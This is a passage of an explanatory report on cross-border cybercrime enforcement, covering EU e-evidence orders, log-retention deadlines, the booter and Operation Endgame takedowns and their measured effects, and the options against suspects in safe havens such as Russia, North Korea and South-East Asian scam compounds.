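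The EU has no such agreement. It began talks with the United States in September 2019, according to the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime*. In August 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, was still urging the two sides to conclude an agreement.

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol, which is not yet in force, would do less but could reach many more countries. A provider that received a direct order for subscriber data from foreign police would have 30 days to comply. If it refused, the police would have to ask the provider's government to enforce the order. States could opt out of direct orders or insist on being told about each one. Traffic data would go through a separate procedure between governments, in which the receiving state should try to serve the order on the company within 45 days and the company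 would then have up to 45 more to comply. Content would still require MLA except in emergencies, when a faster channel through the 24-hour contact points could be used to obtain any stored data, including content.

### The EU's ten-day order

The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, gives EU authorities the strongest of these tools. A prosecutor or judge in one EU state can send a European Production Order directly to a company in another. The regulation covers providers of messaging, hosting, domain-name and other services, including American companies that serve customers in the EU. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

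Every company that offers these services across EU borders must name an office or a legal representative in the EU to receive orders. The company may check that an order is genuine and complete, and it can raise certain legal obstacles, but it may not question the decision to investigate. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* explains that orders for traffic data and content must also meet a threshold for the seriousness of the offence. As a rule, the issuing authority must notify an authority in the state where the company's representative is, and that authority can refuse the order on limited grounds. A matching European Preservation Order freezes data for 60 days, and the authorities can extend it once.

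The Commission proposed these rules in April 2018, so the faster procedure took more than eight years to take effect. It is still incomplete, because companies can only name a representative under national laws that many parliaments have yet to pass. Those laws were due on 18 February 2026, but only Croatia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted them by then, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*. MLex's *Failure to implement e-Evidence Directive prompts warnings to 22 EU countries* (2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against 22 states on 27 March.

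By mid-August, the number of states that had adopted laws had risen to ten. Conventus Law counts eleven because it includes Denmark, which has similar national rules but is outside the EU package. Ireland's law, adopted on 15 July, was probably the most important addition because many large American companies are expected to receive their orders there. Six states, including the Netherlands, had only drafts. Ten showed no public progress, including France, which had sent two-thirds of the EU's emergency requests in Europol's 2024 sample.

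The gaps limit what an investigator can do. In informal guidance in July, the Commission said that authorities could not send an order to a company that had been unable to name a representative because its state had no law for doing so. It also called it risky for authorities to issue orders if their own state hadn't officially designated them. So a German prosecutor could use the new order against a company represented in Dublin, but perhaps not against the Dutch firm that rented the attacker a server.

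The computer system for sending orders wasn't fully working either, but the legal deadlines still apply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reports that the Commission suggested using secure email and companies' own portals in the meantime.

Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, reported on 25 September that authorities had begun using the new powers to issue orders. It doesn't say how many they had issued or how many companies met the legally required ten-day deadline, so there is no public record of compliance. The new system could also slow some investigations, because a few companies told Europol in interviews in late 2025 that they might stop answering voluntary requests once it was running. A Danish officer worried about this because Denmark relies heavily on voluntary disclosure and can't issue the new orders.

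### The objections to direct orders

MLA is slow partly because people check each request, usually including a judge in the country that holds the data. Direct orders remove most of those checks. Privacy advocates object that this makes the company the main defender of its user's rights, with ten days to act and a possible fine if it decides wrongly. The user may not learn about the order until much later.

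Supporters reply that a judge still reviews the most intrusive requests. Under the EU rules, a court in the investigating country must approve any order for content or for most traffic data. The second state is also notified and can refuse, unless the issuing authority has reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect lives in the issuing country and committed the offence there. A journalist investigated by their own government could fall under this exception, and would then depend on that country's courts and the company for protection.

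Subscriber data seem less sensitive, and both the EU rules and the protocol protect them less strictly. This helps police identify who rented a server for an attack, but it can also help them identify the person behind an anonymous account that criticises a minister. That risk is a good reason to choose carefully which states may send direct orders, though I would still keep the orders because investigators often need an offender's name first.

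The sovereignty objection is that one state should not give orders to a company in another. Governments agree to mutual legal assistance (MLA) because they keep the right to refuse. In the Yahoo case, Belgium argued that the company had sought customers in Belgium and so had to meet its obligations there. That argument is persuasive when one country makes it, but if every country did, a company with customers everywhere would have to obey all of them, including governments that jail their critics, and some of its duties would conflict. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, American companies already face this conflict, because an EU order for content may demand material that American law forbids them to disclose.

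The EU rules let a company raise such a conflict and have a court in the issuing state review it. The review protects the company from being punished without a hearing, but it uses up the time the order was supposed to save. An agreement between the two governments would settle the conflict in advance, which is the best argument for finishing the EU-US talks.

### A log that lasts 90 days

Suppose a company deletes its connection logs after 90 days. An attacker logs in on day 0, the victim notices the break-in some weeks later, and on day 30 the police work out which company holds the log. They then have 60 days before the company deletes it. The deadline is the same whether the log is held by an AI company whose hosted model the attacker used or by a hosting firm whose computers the attacker rented to run downloaded weights.

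| Route, starting on day 30 | When the answer is due | Without a preservation order | With a preservation order on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | About day 330, on average | The log is almost certainly gone | The log survives if the police follow up and the order stays in force |
| European Investigation Order | By day 150 | The log survives only if the order reaches the company by day 90 | The log survives |
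| Voluntary request | No deadline | The log survives only if the company acts by day 90 | The police can fall back on a formal route if the company refuses |
| British order under the CLOUD Act agreement | About a week after the company receives it | The log survives if a judge approves the order promptly | Gives the police time to prepare the order |
| Protocol: direct order (not yet in force) | Day 60 | Subscriber data only; the order doesn't cover the log | The log survives, but the police need another route to obtain it |
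| Protocol: order through the other government (not yet in force) | About day 120 | The log survives if the order reaches the company on time, around day 75 | The log survives |
| European Production Order | Day 40, or within 8 hours in an emergency | The log survives | Rarely needed |

Even a preserved log can be deleted before a warrant arrives by the slowest route. American law requires a company to keep data for 90 days after a preservation request, and for another 90 if the police renew it. That protects the log until about day 211, but the warrant may not arrive until day 330. The police have to hope that it arrives sooner or that the company agrees to keep the log longer.

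When investigators start matters as much as which route they use. If the police identify the company on day 85, a preservation request through the 24-hour network may still save the log, but an ordinary MLA request would be too slow. By day 95 the log is gone, and neither the ten-day order nor the ten-month request can recover it.

The table doesn't cover an offender who runs downloaded weights on their own machine, because a preservation order for the prompts would have to go to the offender and would warn them. The police need a search of the offender's home, through MLA or, within most of the EU, an investigation order. They can still use the faster routes to get records from the email provider or the exchange that handled the money, and may learn from those records whose home to search.

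## Do coordinated takedowns reduce cybercrime?

Takedowns reduce some kinds of cybercrime, usually for a few weeks or months. In a takedown, police in several countries seize or disable the servers, domain names and accounts behind a criminal service, ideally all at once. They don't have to arrest anyone, so they can act even when the people who run the service live where those police can't arrest them.

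A takedown may shut down a service, reduce crime, stop criminals from trusting one another, or get help to victims. It can achieve one of these without the others. For example, if a service closes and all its customers move to a competitor, crime does not fall. Researchers have the best counts of crimes for booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, because they can record those attacks without relying on the police.

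### How police build a takedown

Preparation for a takedown starts months earlier with a survey of the target services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the preparations for a large operation against booters in December 2022. Researchers visited every working booter each week, tested it and ranked it by the number of attacks it carried out. Police made test purchases to confirm that the sites sold illegal attacks.

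Investigators then need legal power over each server and domain name, which usually depends on where the hosting firm or registrar is. This was fairly easy with the booters, because 43 of the 49 domains were registered in the United States. It was harder with StealC, an infostealer (malware that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers) that police hit in June 2026. According to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), Microsoft and its partners used American civil court orders against the domains in the United States. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks malware, worked with police on domains elsewhere. Eurojust brought the authorities together beforehand to plan a single week of action, according to its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

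Timing matters because operators who lose one server can warn their customers and move the rest. When police acted against the infostealer Rhadamanthys in November 2025, its developer told customers to stop work and erase their traces. SpyCloud's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys* quotes a customer who wrote on a criminal forum that he had wiped his main server within half an hour. He believed police had hacked the control panel customers used to set up their servers and had quietly collected the passwords before the takedown. This is one criminal's guess, but it would explain how police disrupted more than 1,000 servers in four days.

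Police can point a seized domain name at their own server. Visitors to a seized booter then see a notice that buying attacks is illegal. If the domain was used to control malware, infected computers keep contacting it for instructions. Redirecting that traffic, known as sinkholing, cuts the computers off from the criminals and shows investigators which ones are infected.

Infected computers still carry the malware after a takedown, so police sometimes delete it remotely. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports that in August 2023 the FBI, acting under a US court order, deleted Qakbot, which had infected some 700,000 computers in 230 countries over four years. In June 2026 police cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites that were spreading SocGholish, malware disguised as a browser update. Canadian investigators also helped disinfect 2,488 computers around the world, according to Help Net Security's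 *Law enforcement hits SocGholish*.

Remote cleaning is the most intrusive part of a takedown. Police change a victim's computer without the victim's consent, and the victim may live in another country, where the court order has no force. A faulty clean-up tool could also do damage. Uren reports that a warrant Canada's intelligence service obtained in June 2026 avoided the territorial problem by covering only devices in Canada. The argument for going further is that few owners know their computers are infected, so most of the malware would stay in place if police had to ask each owner first.

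Removing malware from a computer doesn't secure passwords that were already stolen, so police also share the stolen data they seize. The StealC data covered about 353,000 computers and 29.5 million thefts of login details over less than a year. Shadowserver sent the relevant parts to network owners and national response teams, and the public can check some seized data on websites such as Have I Been Pwned. How much this helps depends on how many people then change their passwords, which nobody seems to have measured.

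Seized databases also identify customers. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected booter users and made four arrests (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). They used databases with over 3 million accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. A year earlier, the Dutch shared data from Dutch servers with Poland and other countries, and the data contributed to four arrests, ASIS International reports.

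### The booter takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied two waves of domain seizures. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had already targeted in December.

The researchers hosted the page that visitors saw on the seized domains and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They estimated traffic to the booters' other domains with a commercial web-analytics service, and they tracked attacks using four separate sources covering two years. They also read 1,704 forum posts and about 34,000 Telegram messages to learn how users and operators reacted.

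Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. The other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical name. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. But traffic to the new domains was 80 to 90% lower than traffic to the old ones before December.

Two of the attack counts came from decoy servers called honeypots. In UDP reflection, a common booter attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers' much larger replies flood the victim. A honeypot imitates one of these servers and records the victim's address without sending the flood. The other two counts came from Netscout, a network security company, and from the running totals that booters publish to impress customers.

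Attacks rise and fall with the seasons, so Vu and colleagues fitted a regression model to estimate how many there would have been without the takedown. In this model, a coefficient *b* means that attacks were *e^b* times the expected number. The coefficient for the first honeypot network was −0.499, which means 39% fewer attacks than expected (*e*^−0.499 ≈ 0.61). The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

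| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Fall after allowing for trend and season | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40%. All four sources show a real fall, but the ranges are wide, and attacks were back to normal within about six weeks. Netscout's counts of other types of attack, which booters use less, didn't fall significantly. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

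Even the first result may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. For Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, the same model shows falls of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in Netscout's UDP counts, about as large as the falls a year later. The other two sources show no significant drop that Christmas, so they are the better evidence that the takedown worked.

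Attacks recovered even though the returning sites had few visitors, because the two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, had survived both waves. New small booters also opened. About a quarter of the network addresses that reached the seized domains had visited more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to go. This is displacement, the movement of offenders to another service, method or country after enforcement.

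The booters' return times are a reasonable guide to one kind of AI misuse, in which a criminal downloads a model's weights, runs them on rented servers and sells access to other offenders. Police can seize the servers, but the criminal can rent others and download the weights again within a day or two. Takedowns are less useful in the other two cases, where the model runs on an AI company's computers or the offender's own.

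### How much crime did that prevent?

Suppose a takedown cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks and they then return to normal. If attacks are otherwise spread evenly over the year, the takedown prevents 0.30 × 6/52, or about 3.5%, of a year's attacks. Keeping attacks 30% lower all year would take nearly nine such operations, and the second wave suggests that they wouldn't all work as well as the first.

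Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, measured earlier police actions in a similar way, so the same sum works for those.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
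| First wave, December 2022 | About 30% | 6 weeks | 3.5% |
| Second wave, May 2023 | None detected | – | About 0 |

The biggest effect came from the action that took the least effort, a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, the main English-language forum where booters advertised. After the call, the owner closed the section that carried the ads. But the call followed a run of arrests and some of the largest attacks then on record, so it probably wasn't the only cause. Takedowns can also provoke offenders. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks.

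*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) seriously challenges the 2018 result. It examined traffic at two internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. After the FBI's seizures, much less traffic went to the misconfigured servers that booters misuse, but neither the traffic hitting victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. The paper attributes this to the FBI having seized only the booters' websites, which left the servers online for anyone else to use.

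Collier and colleagues reply that the Kopp study covered only about four months and so couldn't account for seasonal changes. The results may also differ because Kopp and colleagues counted systems under attack only for large attacks through the NTP protocol, whereas Collier and colleagues saw the fall mostly in attacks through LDAP and DNS. A fall of about a third is still the better estimate because it is based on years of data, but it is less certain than its narrow range of 27 to 37% suggests.

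Britain's National Crime Agency also tried advertising. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it paid for Google adverts that told people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing, and the growth stopped. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the British slope fell from 3.2 to almost exactly zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Vu and colleagues put the cost of the adverts at only a few thousand pounds.

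The effect wore off soon after the adverts ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. This was also not a randomised experiment, so something else happening in Britain at the time may have caused the effect. But it makes sense that adverts would work on these customers, since many were young and some thought booters were legal. Under 3% of visits to the seized domains came through a public proxy, a simple way to hide one's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

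Warnings like these wouldn't deter a ransomware gang, which knows it is breaking the law. But they could reach a teenager searching for an AI model to help with hacking, before he has chosen between a hosted model and a downloaded one.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, is the largest test of repeated takedowns. It targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs access to computers. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gangs often buy access to the victim's network from a supplier, so in theory, taking down one supplier hinders many gangs.

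In the latest round, police in nine countries announced on 12 November 2026 that they had seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The table gives the authorities' own totals for the main rounds and the services known to have come back.

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
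| May 2024 | Bumblebee, SystemBC, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee within five |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | About 300 | About 650 | DanaBot within six months |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | 20 | Rhadamanthys attempted a return after three weeks |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | StealC servers again by November |
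| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | Too early to tell |

After takedowns, malware services have tended to stay offline for months, while booters came back in days. Booters probably return sooner because they need little more than a website and some rented capacity, whereas malware operators also have to rebuild their network of infected computers and win back paying customers.

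Rhadamanthys is the best-documented case. SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen login data, found that new infections had dropped to almost nothing a month after the takedown. The developer had reopened his sales site by then, but many customers had lost their data, and police had publicly accused him of stealing the most valuable information from them. Customers also couldn't tell whether the new site was his or a police trap. SpyCloud isn't neutral, because it took part in the operation, and one month is a short time over which to judge the effect.

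The order in which infostealers spread also shows displacement. After police took down Redline and Meta in October 2024, SpyCloud saw infections with a rival, Lumma, surge. After police acted against Lumma in May 2025, Rhadamanthys became one of the leading infostealers, according to Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025). Infections with another rival, Vidar, had already been rising for two months when Rhadamanthys was taken down, and they kept rising afterward, so the takedown can't explain all of the increase.

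SpyCloud still thinks total new infections fell, which would mean displacement was only partial. Moving to new malware takes criminals time and money. Help Net Security's *Rhadamanthys infostealer operation disrupted by law enforcement* quotes the security firm Proofpoint, which predicted in November 2025 that Rhadamanthys customers might turn to CastleRAT or other malware. A year later, CastleRAT was the largest target of the latest round.

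### Why counting servers doesn't measure crime

Police announce how many servers they seized because they can count them on the day of the operation, but that number is a poor measure of harm. In the November 2026 round, police took 120 servers from CastleRAT and only 14 from Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. But according to the US Department of Justice, Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. Seizing its 14 servers may well have been more valuable than seizing CastleRAT's 120.

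The number of servers also depends on how a service is built. Rhadamanthys customers set up their own servers, which helps explain why that round's total was so high.

A higher count can even mean that an earlier takedown failed. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), the Dutch police announcement of the November round, says that officers had watched for new StealC servers since the June takedown and, with their partners, had removed 102 by November. That is good police work, but over 40% of the servers in the latest total belonged to a service that police had already taken down in June.

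Some of the totals are also unreliable. For the June 2026 round, Eurojust reports 326 servers, while *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (2026), from the Canadian police (RCMP), reports 36. Both report 142 domains, so the 36 is probably a typing error.

Better measures would be new infections per day, ransom payments and the number of attacks, each compared with a projection of its earlier trend. Independent researchers have made this kind of comparison thoroughly for booters. Nobody has published anything comparable for Endgame as a whole, so we don't know how much ransomware it has prevented.

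### Emotet, LockBit, AlphaBay and Hansa

Three other operations show how much the method matters. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under criminals' control, and its operators sold access to other gangs. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. They then used Emotet's own update system to send a file that removed the malware from infected computers on 25 April. Emotet came back in November 2021 with help from computers infected with TrickBot. By January 2022, the security firm Check Point again ranked it the world's most widespread malware.

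Emotet took ten months to return, longer than any of the returns in the Endgame table. Remote cleaning is a likely reason, since Emotet's operators couldn't just reconnect to their old victims. Where police seize servers and leave the cleaning to owners, infections can last for years. Vu and colleagues mention Conficker, a botnet that still had millions of infected machines years after defenders sinkholed it.

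LockBit was the most widely used ransomware of 2022. Its developers leased the software to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins and shared the ransoms. In February 2024 agencies from 12 countries seized its servers and got into its internal systems. LockBit's website was online again within a week, so by that measure the operation had failed.

However, Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%, according to *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites Chainalysis figures showing that the average payout fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. These financial figures are better evidence than LockBit's published list of victims, because a gang can invent victims to look strong.

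In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit and published the database behind its control panel. Castaño and colleagues found 75 users in it, 62 of them labelled as newbies, and judged from the usernames that at least seven had been members before the takedown. The list fits the idea that experienced affiliates had lost confidence in LockBit, since a gang with a good reputation wouldn't need to rely so heavily on beginners. But LockBit had also begun selling cheap memberships for $777 to find new talent, which would have brought in beginners anyway.

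Some of LockBit's affiliates moved to other gangs, so an 80% fall in its revenue doesn't mean victims paid 80% less overall. Chainalysis estimated that total ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024. The operation against LockBit may have contributed to that, but another large gang also collapsed that year, and more victims refused to pay.

Police used displacement to their advantage in the operation against AlphaBay and Hansa, two hidden online markets that sold mainly drugs. Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa in June 2017 and kept it running. When American authorities and their partners closed AlphaBay in July, its customers moved in large numbers to Hansa, where the police recorded their messages and delivery addresses for about two weeks before closing it too.

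Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh (2018) followed sellers who moved to Dream Market after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. They found that Hansa's closure disrupted sellers more than earlier takedowns had, including AlphaBay's. Sellers from Hansa had reason to think that police knew who they were, while sellers from AlphaBay could mostly carry on under the same names.

British police tried something similar with booters. Before the first wave of seizures in December 2022, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters to attract displaced customers and warn those who registered. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest was gone after a week. The agency revealed in March 2023 that it ran the sites, and users on HackForums began warning each other about fakes. Vu and colleagues also found that users there talked about arrest more than they had five years earlier,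 when they had mostly mocked the police as incompetent.

Running a fake or captured service creates problems that a seizure doesn't. On Hansa, police let drug sales continue for weeks to gather evidence. Police running a fake booter could avoid causing harm by never carrying out an attack, but a captured malware service would be harder to run without harming anyone. Defendants may also argue entrapment, meaning that the police induced them to commit the crime.

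### Keep hitting them, or leave the market alone?

Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn, which has to be repeated because the grass grows back. In *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware* (2025), he welcomes Endgame's second strike against Bumblebee and TrickBot. A service that police attack every few months has to spend money on rebuilding, and its customers can't rely on it. Proofpoint expects some malware sellers to become stricter about who can buy, which should keep out some beginners.

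The booter results support this only in part. The second wave cut traffic to the returning sites by 70%, but the visitors were back two weeks later and the number of attacks barely changed. Operators had also become quicker. The nine booters that lost their domains twice typically had a new one working within an hour of registering it. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave drove out the least committed operators, which would leave the most determined for the second.

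Critics worry that takedowns fragment the market, leaving police to chase many small services instead of a few large ones. After HackForums closed its booter section, customers scattered to Discord and Telegram channels, where they are harder to monitor. When services are small, police also have to map more of them and obtain more court orders for each attack they prevent.

But takedowns don't always fragment a market. In 2018 the FBI's seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60% of the business. In 2022 the biggest booters stayed roughly the same size while small ones filled the gap. Whether fragmentation is bad also depends on the crime. Beginners have more trouble finding a small, unreliable booter than a large one that advertises, and Vu and colleagues would count it as a success if only skilled people could still launch these attacks. Keeping beginners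 out matters less for ransomware, because a few competent affiliates can do enormous damage with whatever software they can get.

On balance, repeated takedowns seem worthwhile when police combine them with cleaning infected computers, warning customers and long-term monitoring, as Endgame increasingly does. Repeatedly seizing websites without these other measures seems to achieve too little for the effort. It also encourages operators to register their domains outside the United States. In the first booter wave, 88% of the seized domains were registered there, compared with 69% in the second. The second figure comes from only 13 domains, but an operator who expects another seizure has an obvious reason to choose a registrar that the FBI can't reach.

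## What can be done when suspects live beyond the reach of arrest?

If police can't arrest a suspect, they can charge or name him, offer a reward, wait for him to travel, or seize his money. Governments can also impose sanctions on him or have their intelligence and military agencies hack him. These measures have made crime harder for some offenders and put a few in prison, but many offenders in safe havens stay free for years.

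A safe haven is a state that will not or cannot arrest, prosecute or extradite offenders on its territory. Some states refuse to hand over suspects, some protect or even employ them, and some have police who are too weak or too corrupt to act. Foreign training and equipment can help weak police, but not where the government sides with the offender.

### How extradition works

Extradition is the handover of a suspect to another state for trial. To extradite the man in Kenya who attacked the Japanese retailer, Japan would send Kenya its arrest warrant and a summary of the evidence. A Kenyan court would then decide whether the attack was a crime in both countries (dual criminality) and serious enough for extradition. Courts can also refuse if the charges look political or the suspect is likely to face ill-treatment. In many countries a minister makes the final decision.

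Most states prefer to extradite under a treaty, and Japan has long had extradition treaties with only the United States and South Korea. Japan's best hope might be for Kenya to prosecute the man. Even close allies sometimes refuse extradition. In 2018 the High Court in London blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American agencies, largely because of his health.

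Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution forbids it, and Germany's allows it only to other EU states and international courts, while Britain and the United States do extradite theirs. Refusal need not create a safe haven, because the Budapest Convention requires a state that refuses for this reason to pass the case to its own prosecutors if asked. Russia never joined, so it has no such duty.

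### Russia protects some hackers

Evil Corp, a Moscow gang built around one family, shows how far state protection can go. According to the National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024), the gang extorted $300 million from victims worldwide. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services assigned it cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members. After the United States charged the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, in December 2019, his father-in-law, a former senior officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities left them alone.

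Russia can arrest hackers when it wants to. In January 2022, after American requests, the FSB raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and cooperation with the United States collapsed. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment data. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 but released for time served.

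Moscow has also jailed a security officer for taking bribes from cybercriminals. The Atlantic Council's *Take the bribe but watch your back* (2024) argues that the Kremlin was defending its protection racket, not trying to crack down on cybercrime. This would explain why occasional arrests haven't made Russia a dependable partner.

### North Korea steals for itself

In North Korea the state is the offender, so there is nobody to ask for an extradition. Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group within days. It also cites Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, which attributes almost 90% of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks to North Korea and puts the total since 2021 at more than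 $13 billion.

North Korea also earns money from IT workers who use American identities to get remote jobs. Fortune (2026) describes thousands of trained men working from China, Russia and elsewhere. Their host countries have shown little interest in handing them over to the United States.

### South-East Asia's scam compounds

In Myanmar and Cambodia, criminal groups run guarded compounds where workers defraud people online, often through fake romances and investments. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that the groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run these scams. Some of Myanmar's compounds are on land controlled by militias that profit from them, so the national police couldn't close them even if they tried. In Cambodia, campaigners have long accused officials of protecting the owners.

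China has had more success than Western governments in getting suspects abroad handed over. Its police said Myanmar had handed over about 41,000 fraud suspects in 2023, after Beijing put pressure on the authorities and armed groups along the border. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, but in January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China, where he was born. A powerful neighbour can therefore get a country with weak or corrupt enforcement to act, but the neighbour will put its own victims first. A commission that advises the US Congress has warned that China's pressure gives the gangs a reason to defraud Americans instead of Chinese people.

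### Charges, names and rewards

Prosecutors often charge people they don't expect to arrest soon. A public indictment sets out the evidence, gives other states grounds to detain the suspect, and can remain in force for many years. A prison sentence can come more than a decade after the crime. Ahmad Umar Agha hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 while hacking in support of the Assad government, and an American court sentenced him to 42 months in prison in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade*).

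Indictments have had no visible effect on North Korea's hackers. *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Delivers Remarks* announced charges against three of them in 2021, more than two years after the investigation became public. Since then, the average reported loss per attack has risen from $50 million to $185 million, according to Chainalysis. Prosecutors in Georgia later charged four more North Koreans with stealing over $900,000, and The Block's *North Koreans posed as US citizens to steal crypto and data* lists them as fugitives.

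Charges work better against helpers who can be arrested. The fake IT workers need someone in the United States to receive company laptops and keep them online. In November 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*, four Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities pleaded guilty. Even so, the security firm CrowdStrike, cited in Fortune, found that the scheme's activity doubled in 2025. Better detection may explain part of that increase, but the prosecutions had not ended the scheme.

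Police can also name a suspect to make other criminals wary of him. In October 2024 the National Crime Agency exposed Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets' deputy, as a customer of the ransomware gang LockBit, using data from LockBit's own systems. Earlier publicity had led Evil Corp's members to abandon online accounts and restrict their movements. But three years after the United States named Igor Turashev, another leading member, his company came third in a programming contest run by the Wagner mercenary group. Naming can also be unfair, since a person who never gets a trial has no good way to correct a mistake.

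Rewards are meant to turn a suspect's friends and rivals into informants. The best-documented success came in 2004, when informants told Microsoft who had written the Sasser worm. Police in Germany arrested the 18-year-old author, and Microsoft paid $250,000. The United States has offered $5 million for Yakubets since 2019 but has not caught him. An informant in Moscow can reveal where he lives, but that doesn't help if the local police won't arrest him.

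### Waiting for suspects to travel

A suspect who is safe from arrest at home may still be arrested on holiday abroad. In November 2025, Thai police detained Denis Obrezko, a Russian programmer who had once worked for the FSB, at his hotel in Phuket. Thailand extradited him to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of hacking nearly a dozen American companies and government agencies. He has pleaded not guilty, according to KosovaPress' *Një haker i dyshuar i FSB-së ruse që udhëtoi në Tajlandë*, an Albanian-language version of a Radio Free Europe article.

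Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* calls arrests of Russian hackers abroad relatively rare these days. They were once common enough that Moscow accused the United States of hunting Russian citizens. Russian hackers may have learned to stay at home, and the war in Ukraine has left them with fewer places to go. Being unable to travel is a real penalty for wealthy hackers, but it is a mild punishment for running a ransomware gang.

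Even a convicted hacker may not serve the full sentence. In August 2024 the United States released two Russian hackers in a large prisoner swap. One was Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years after American agents detained him in the Maldives in 2014. In February 2025 the United States traded Alexander Vinnik for an American teacher. Vinnik had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy involving the cryptocurrency exchange he ran. These swaps brought innocent people home, but they also gave Russia a reason to detain more foreigners to trade for its hackers.

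### Sanctions

American sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with him. When a ransomware gang is sanctioned, many of its victims can't legally pay it. Foreign banks often comply too, because they need access to dollars.

Evil Corp is the best test of sanctions. After it was sanctioned in December 2019, the gang stopped using Dridex, its main malware, and switched to SocGholish to get into victims' networks. It also launched a series of ransomware strains under new names, which helped hide its involvement. The National Crime Agency concludes that the gang's success and influence have dwindled since then. However, the agency supported the American action, so it isn't a neutral judge, and the gang had already begun to split in mid-2019.

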